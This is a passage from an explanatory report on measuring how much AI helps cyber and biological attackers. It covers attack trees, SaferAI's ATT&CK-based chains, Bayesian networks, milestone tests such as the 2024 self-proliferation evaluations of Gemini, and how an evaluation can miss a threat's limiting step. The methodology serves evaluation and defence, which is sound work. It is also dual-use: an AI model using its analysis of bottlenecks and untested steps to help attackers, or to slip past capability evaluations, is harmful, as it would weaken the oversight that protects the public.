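A new model then raises the chance of success at C from 0.1 to 0.9 but doesn't help with B. The true P rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.1), or 81%. The test of B accurately shows that B is as hard as before, so the analyst still calculates 4.5% and is falsely reassured.

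A harmless simulation of the whole task might have revealed the missing route before the new model arrived. If people made 100 simulated attempts, the analyst's tree would predict four or five successes, but about 13 would succeed. The simulation would show this difference only if its rules let participants use the route the analyst had missed.

Schneier acknowledges that an analyst may forget an attack, so he recommends having someone else add to the tree and repeating this as necessary, possibly over several months. Other people can add routes they know about, but they are less likely to think of one that nobody could use before AI. Murray and colleagues, who built SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks, acknowledge that their method can't handle entirely new AI-enabled attacks. It also has trouble with known attacks that nobody currently attempts, because it multiplies the starting number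 of attackers, which is zero for these attacks.

### SaferAI's chain of tactics

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for their models and gave three reasons for not using full ones. An analyst would have to draw the tree for a specific computer network, so it wouldn't capture the different effects AI would have on other networks. Data about particular network setups is also sparse. Finally, a full tree might need more estimates than experts could provide, and a model with so many dependencies could *overfit*, meaning it would match quirks in a small amount of data instead of the general pattern.

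The number of estimates can grow very quickly as steps are added. A table covering every combination of success and failure at 14 steps would need 16,383 probabilities. A chain in which the attacker must complete every step needs only 14, each conditional on success at all earlier steps.

The team therefore used a chain based on the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which had 14 at the time. They included a tactic only if failing at it could ruin the whole attack, and then treated it as necessary. Experts estimated the chance of success at each tactic given success at the one before. If an attack repeated a tactic, such as moving from one computer to another, the experts gave a single probability for all the uses together.

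Some tactics divide into *techniques*, the specific methods an attacker could use. The model combines these in one of three ways:

- AND: the attacker needs every technique.
- OR: any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE: any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

The difference between OR and CHOICE matters in the worked tree. If the attacker can try only one of B and C, and picks the better one, P is 9% instead of 13%. Raising B from 0.05 to 0.09 would then leave P unchanged, because C would still be the better choice, but raising B to 1 would increase P tenfold.

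Murray and colleagues did not subdivide tactics with a very high chance of success, because the extra detail would hardly change the result. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the first estimate being right.

In some of the models, the team set the chance of success at researching the target and preparing resources to 100%, since an attack can't start without them. Experts then have to remember to count AI help with these tactics as more attempts or a better chance of success at later tactics. DeepMind's experts had ranked researching the target second in cost among the seven phases. The phase can therefore be a bottleneck in cost even though its chance of success can't rise any further in the model.

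### Which tactics gained most from AI

Murray and colleagues compared tactics using Shapley values, which divide a total effect among its causes. In their model, a tactic's share depends on the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies its chance of success. In their summary, the tactics that gain most from AI are getting into a network, running malicious code, and causing the final disruption or damage. The detailed results also include moving through the network and gaining higher permissions.

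The results don't follow a consistent pattern. Getting into the network is among the most important tactics in many of the scenarios, but in some its estimated chance of success falls when attackers use AI. This fall may be an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, who often gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates. Narrower ranges could lower the average even when the simulated experts expected AI to make little difference.

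For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, which is some reason to take the simulated probabilities for the other models seriously. Murray and colleagues still advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures for the best AI also rely on benchmark results from 2025, so they don't describe the help available from late-2026 AI models.

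Even accurate shares would not identify the limiting step, because they show where the experts expect AI to help, and AI may give no help with the step that stops attackers. For model A in the earlier five-step example, the same calculation would give the fourth step 41% of the credit and the fifth none, although the fifth was the limiting step. Evaluators who want to know where future help would matter most also need to know the headroom of each tactic.

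### What Bayesian networks add

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with probabilities attached. It can include causes that several steps share. Suppose a quarter of the targets in the worked tree have weak defences. B succeeds against these 20% of the time and C succeeds 40% of the time, while both always fail against the rest. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but P is now 11.7% instead of 13.05%, because B and C tend to succeed against the same targets.

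The network can also update its estimates. If an attacker has tried B and failed, the target is more likely to have strong defences, so the chance that C will work falls from 10% to 8.4%. An ordinary tree that treats the steps as independent would leave it at 10%. In a plain chain, a shared cause instead raises P, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled actors.

SaferAI's models are a simple kind of Bayesian network. The same benchmark score affects the estimates for several tactics, so a more capable AI system can improve many of them at once. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook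 dependence between events.

Another advantage is that an analyst can enter ranges instead of single numbers. SaferAI ran a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and recalculated the risk. An analyst could also calculate every step's risk achievement worth in each draw and count how often each step ranked highest. If one step ranked highest in 55% of draws and another in 40%, testing both would be sensible.

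This is different from asking which estimates make the result most uncertain. SaferAI's team compared the uncertainty from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They found that all four contributed similar amounts, so better data on any one would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks partly because fault trees have a static structure that makes them hard to update as AI systems change. Analysts can put new numbers into a fault tree too, so a Bayesian network is only easier to update. It can also go out of date, and the paper says people need to review both its structure and its numbers regularly. The paper also notes that nobody yet has objective data for checking a network's estimates of intolerable AI risk.

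### Guessed numbers and attackers who change route

Both trees and networks depend on numbers that are often guesses. Attackers publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes. Targets may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found that information is rare on how likely a particular kind of attacker is to succeed at each step against a particular kind of defender. Companies that sell security products may also exaggerate a threat to increase demand. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives this warning about industry reports on phishing.

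Errors in estimating the hard steps distort the results most. If the true chances at B and C were three times as high as the analyst thought, P would be 36% instead of 13%, and making either step certain would multiply P by 2.5 instead of 6.9. B and C would still rank above A, but the danger from AI help would look quite different. The estimate for A is already 90%, so the true chance can be at most 1.11 times as high.

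Better data may not cover the steps where it would be most useful. Touzet and colleagues found that whether people quantify a part of an AI risk scenario depends more on whether they can measure it than on how much it matters. An attack tree could therefore combine well-supported numbers for the easily scored steps with a guess for the limiting step, and readers could not tell this from the final probability.

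The comparison with engineering is also limited because attackers react to obstacles. A pump doesn't fail in a new way because engineers have strengthened one of its parts, but a thief who can't afford a bribe may try threats. Murray and colleagues give the real example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A model that treats encryption as necessary would still count it as a possible bottleneck, even though the group can make money without it.

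SaferAI's models leave out alternative routes through an attack, so they can make an obstacle look harder to overcome than it is. They also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond, which could make attacks look easier than they are. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

### The Golden Gate Institute's simpler version

An analyst without reliable probabilities can still ask what keeps the number of attacks from rising. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* lists the steps in a type of attack and marks whether each is a bottleneck. It calls a step *rate-limiting* if the step quickly becomes harder as attackers do more of it. For example, a ransomware group may run out of vulnerable companies. Retaliation and other responses to a rise in attacks, called *thermostatic effects*, can also keep the number of attacks low.

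On this view, an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no important thermostatic effect is holding the rate down, and defenders don't get as much help as attackers. The first condition is stricter than the chain formula, in which doubling the chance of success at any step doubles P. Suppose a criminal group can prepare 50 attacks a week but can launder the proceeds of only 20. AI that doubles the number it can prepare doesn't increase the number it can profit from.

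The Golden Gate Institute applies this reasoning to attacks that overload websites with traffic. It expects AI to have little effect on the simplest kind, because attackers need a supply of easily compromised machines and profitable, unprotected targets. It expects more attacks that imitate real visitors, because attackers have to tailor these to each website and AI can do that work.

For targeted phishing, the analysis marks five of nine steps as bottlenecks: finding targets, deceiving them, moving through the network, gaining higher permissions, and finding valuable data. The only possible ratings are yes, no and "depends", so the analysis can't rank the five, and an evaluator who can fund only one test would need other evidence to choose. Its forecasts start from GPT-4 and treat capable AI agents as a future development, so they are now less useful than its method.

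The Golden Gate Institute acknowledges that DeepMind's study is far more detailed and has much better data. But it points out that the study doesn't discuss softer skills such as money laundering, which criminals need after the technical part of an attack. If laundering is a criminal group's limiting step, an AI system could remove that limit without scoring higher on either benchmark SaferAI used.

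## Test designs that keep the limiting step in view

Once evaluators have headroom estimates from experts or an attack tree, they can compare them with their existing tests to see which hard steps are untested.

### Coverage tables

A *coverage table* has one row for each step in the threat model. In each row, evaluators enter the step's estimated headroom or cost share, any test that involves the step, and the result. If there is no test, they leave a blank. The table below uses invented tests to show this for the five-step example and model A, the good general assistant.

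| Step | Headroom | Test | Model A's score | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | Multiple-choice questions | 95% | Acting on the answer |
| 2 | 1.4 | Written problems with fixed answers | 95% | Noticing that there is a problem |
| 3 | 1.7 | Task on one computer | 95% | Flaws carried over from earlier steps |
| 4 | 2 | Simulated task | 95% | Time pressure |
| 5 | 50 (12 to 100) | | | |

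Four of the five steps have a test, but together they account for only 31% of the total difficulty on the logarithmic measure. The fifth step, whose row is blank, accounts for the other 69%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends mapping tests onto a catalogue such as ATT&CK, so that evaluators don't measure only one class of threat. The map shows where tests are missing, and the headroom column helps evaluators decide which gaps to fill first.

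The last row gives a range because experts might put the unaided chance anywhere between 1% and 8%. Step 5 has the most headroom at both extremes, so this disagreement doesn't affect which test to build next.

A coverage table will be wrong if the headrooms are wrong, and it will omit any route that nobody thought of. Readers therefore need to know where the numbers came from, which developers don't always explain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that promised a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely threat models, including the bottlenecks. The developer didn't explain how it would identify them, and the reviewers gave it 25% for how precisely it defined its method.

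### Reporting each step separately

Evaluators can also publish a result for each step instead of an average, and set a rule for the overall result. Under this rule, a model that fails the limiting step doesn't pass the suite, however well it does on the other steps. If evaluators haven't tested the limiting step, they report the overall result as undetermined.

Ordinary benchmarks already report strict and partial scores together. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and present information from the web, has one strict measure and three partial ones. Suppose a task has three checkpoints, and an agent completes the first two and half the steps in the third. Its strict score is zero. It gets 67% if only finished checkpoints count, and 83% if unfinished checkpoints earn partial credit.

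Scoring each step separately can still miss failures that don't belong to any one step. *HeLM* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, gives partial credit for completed subtasks and separately records whether the robot followed the right order and stopped when it had finished. Under strict scoring, the comparison methods fell to almost zero on most tasks because of errors in order and stopping that partial credit had hidden. A step-by-step report should therefore also cover how the steps fit together.

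A test report also needs to state the number of attempts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tested small coding agents, points out that a task an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved in eight runs. In the five-step example, a model that raised the success rate of the fifth step from 2% to 10% would make end-to-end success five times as likely, but evaluators who ran eight attempts at that step would have the same 43% chance of seeing no successes and recording a failure. They would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

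Results also depend on how much text the model can process in each attempt. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of that amount raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within the number of attempts and amount of text tested, and an attacker may be able to use more of either.

### Tests that start partway

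If a model gets stuck at the second step, the test doesn't measure whether it could do the third. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the model a finished version of the earlier steps and starting the test from there. They prepare a starting point for each step, run a number of attempts from it, and calculate a separate success rate for each step.

In the best-known early use, from 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could carry out tasks related to self-proliferation. They divided each task into milestones and ran the agent ten times from the start of each one. Cybench, also from 2024, allows a similar test because its challenges can be run with or without the steps supplied. According to Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the best model without guidance solved 17.5% of the challenges, while the best model given the steps completed 46.8%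 of those steps. The two figures come from different models and different measures, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much the models struggled to find the steps themselves.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes a less formal version that AISI has used, in which a person gives an agent hints between its actions to see how close it is to a solution. He also explains that AISI starts the model inside its simulated networks because there are many ways to get in, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do once inside.

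Suppose a model fails every attempt at every step. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how much reassurance this provides, and found that it depends on what an attacker loses after a failure. Let there be k steps, each with a small success probability p, and let the attacker make B attempts in total, where each attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is approximately

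P ≈ B × p^k

If the attacker keeps all completed steps, it is approximately

P ≈ (B × p)^k / k!

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their exact version to one of the 2024 tasks, on which the models had failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an attacker could make while evaluators remained 97.5% confident that the chance of finishing was at most 1%. The limit was 185 attempts if each failure erased all progress, but only 10 if the attacker kept that progress.

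Software attackers may often be able to keep their progress between attempts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harmless system for collecting examples of computer use. Whenever the agent reaches a milestone, the system saves the whole workspace and the agent's notes, and the next attempt starts from there. An attacker who controls the machine could do the same, but couldn't undo being noticed by the target or recover materials used up in a failed experiment.

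Between these extremes, the limiting part of a chain can be a stretch of steps the attacker must complete without a failure. If each step has a 10% chance of success, a step whose result the attacker can save takes about 10 attempts on average, while three steps the attacker must complete in one go take about 1,100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, when success is rare and the number of attempts is large, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the steps in stretches the attacker will probably not finish, and uses almost none on stretches the attacker is nearly certain to finish.

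These calculations assume that the model succeeds at least as often from prepared starting points as it would in a real attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that this assumption is not checked in the tests, and they cite a 2024 analysis in which Højmark and colleagues found that milestone-based estimates can understate end-to-end success.

A shared cause can produce this, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled actors. Prepared starting points can also cause errors in the other direction, because they are tidier than a model's own work. Evaluators could reduce that problem by using saved states that earlier agents reached, though these would come only from agents that got that far.

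### Whole-chain simulations and human trials

Testers who simulate the whole route don't need to identify the limiting step first, but models may rarely finish the simulation. Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

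Human trials have the same weakness and cost more. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends choosing the smallest uplift that would matter, for example a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 10% of people succeed without AI, this takes roughly 28 people in each group. If only 1% succeed, it takes about 470, so trials of a harder limiting step need more people. Of the nine public uplift evaluations the paper lists, four don't give a sample size and two had ten people or fewer in each group.

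The paper also recommends comparing three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-only group helps show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether the uplift lies within a range they chose beforehand as acceptable.

Even a large trial leaves out the obstacles its organisers remove, and it soon becomes outdated. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such studies perhaps once a year, not for every model. It proposes using each study to find *correlates of uplift*, which are results from cheap tests that track success in the trial. If one model leads participants into a common mistake and another doesn't, researchers can check whether a written test of the method involved also separates the two models. If it does, they could run it on every new model.

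The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests using simulations to set the thresholds for bottleneck tests. This is probably the best use of an expensive trial, but it requires enough successes and failures to compare. So few people finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial that its records of partial progress and mistakes are likely to be more useful for setting thresholds than the number who finished.

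### Checking that a proxy task works

Any of these designs can fail if a proxy task doesn't predict performance on the real step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* outlines a way to check this. Researchers describe each task by 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge and materials it needs, and how easy it is to detect. They use these features to calculate how similar two tasks are. They then measure uplift on many pairs of safe tasks to find how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. Finally, they apply that relationship to the dangerous task, which they can't test directly.

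In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, the proxy is designing a harmless laboratory procedure and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. These belong to different steps of a threat, yet the formula gives them a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. With the other numbers unchanged, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The paper acknowledges that researchers would have to estimate the real values from data.

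The standard for a valid proxy is also inconsistent. The main text's R² threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25. A proxy that just met the appendix's threshold would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target.

For a limiting step, the choice of validation tasks matters at least as much as the cut-off. A proxy could predict uplift well on tasks that resemble the easy steps but fail on the limiting one. Researchers should therefore include safe tasks that are difficult in the same way as the limiting step, such as diagnosing an unexpected failure or working without raising suspicion. Among the studies the paper reviews, none has yet published a set of comparisons between predicted and measured uplift on such tasks for a dangerous capability.

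### Why the bottleneck moves

Suppose a route has three steps, which an unaided actor completes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02. One model raises the probability of completing the third step, and a later model also raises that of the second. The table gives each step's probability, with its headroom in brackets.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | End-to-end success | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
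| Unaided | 0.5 (2) | 0.3 (3.3) | 0.02 (50) | 0.3% | 3 |
| With the first model | 0.5 (2) | 0.3 (3.3) | 0.6 (1.7) | 9% | 2 |
| With the later model | 0.5 (2) | 0.9 (1.1) | 0.6 (1.7) | 27% | 1 |

Tripling the chance of success at the second step would have added only 0.6 percentage points to end-to-end success before the first model, but it adds 18 points afterwards. Evaluators who kept testing only the third step would see no change between the two models, although the second is three times as dangerous.

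Testers can decide in advance when to repeat the analysis. In this example, the third step stops being the bottleneck once its probability passes 0.3, so a result near that level should prompt them to reanalyze the whole chain. Other triggers don't depend on testing the limiting step. CSIS recommends reassessment after any material change in a model's performance, and AISI notes that its estimates can change significantly with a later version of the same model.

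Developments outside the model can also change which step limits the threat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools may turn some physical barriers into information problems, which AI can help with more easily. It suggests tracking the estimated probability of each stage over time and treating a steady rise at the physical stages as a warning. An evaluator who had stopped estimating those stages because AI didn't affect them would miss that rise.

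### How to read a set of results

The results of these tests can fit together in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Pattern of results | What evaluators can conclude | Do the subtask gains forecast end-to-end success? |
|---|---|---|
| Other steps improve and the limiting step is untested | No overall verdict | No |
| Other steps improve and the model keeps failing the limiting step | The obstacle remains for this actor and budget, if there is no way around it | Only up to the product of the other steps' headrooms |
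| The limiting step improves for the actor | Success rises by about the same factor, and another step may now limit | Yes, if the other steps stay the same |
| All steps improve and have similar headrooms | Success rises by a larger factor than the average score | Yes |
| The model passes every step separately but fails the whole chain | The difficulty lies in joining the steps, or in a step nobody listed | No |
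| The model fails a step's test but completes the whole chain | There is another route, or the test is too strict | No, until evaluators correct the list or the test |
| A small trial finds no difference | Only effects outside the confidence interval are unlikely | The trial can't tell |

In biology, the evidence so far best fits a mix of the first and last rows. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial was too small to settle whether such gains carry over to finished work, so the gain is evidence about writing protocols but doesn't reliably predict how many people would finish.

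The third row requires uplift for the actor in the threat model, and a model's own score may not measure that uplift. A gain on the limiting step predicts end-to-end success only if actors who get past that step are as likely to complete the later steps as they were before the gain.

### Secrecy, misnamed steps and cheap tests

A published list of headrooms could help attackers by showing them which problem to solve first. People who have tried and failed may already know where they got stuck, but someone choosing between routes might not know where each one is hardest. Developers of realistic biological tests already face a similar trade-off between secrecy and outside scrutiny. SecureBio suggests they can ease this trade-off a little by sharing a private test with independent auditors and publishing a detailed account of the method.

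Developers could apply the same compromise to a coverage table by publishing it with letters in place of the steps' names, broad bands for the headrooms, and the number of attempts at each test. An auditor would check what the letters stand for. Readers would then know whether the hardest step had a test without learning what that step was, but they would have to trust the auditor on whether the developer had correctly identified it. Google DeepMind has already published information at this level of detail for cyberattacks, giving average cost shares for seven broad phases.

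If evaluators spend their whole budget on one step and it turns out not to be the bottleneck, they are no better off than if they had tested the easy steps. They can reduce this risk by testing every step that could plausibly be the bottleneck and occasionally running a simulation that doesn't depend on their guess about which step that is. This costs more than testing one step, so evaluators with a small budget may have to cover fewer threat models.

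Broad, quick tests remain useful as an early warning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and some developers monitor test scores while a model is still in training. Partial credit makes these tests more sensitive. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, gave ten models credit for reaching checkpoints in ten hacking challenges. The best model averaged 35%, and agents did worst where a challenge required unusual discoveries or long adaptation. If later models scored much higher on those challenges, that would be a good reason to run more intensive tests, even if nobody knew how the improvement would affect a real attack.

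A sharp rise in the score on an easy-to-run test should therefore trigger a test of the limiting step, but a flat score isn't a reason to skip that test. The Forum notes that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while appearing less capable on traditional benchmarks. It advises asking experts in those cases which bottlenecks the new ability might remove.
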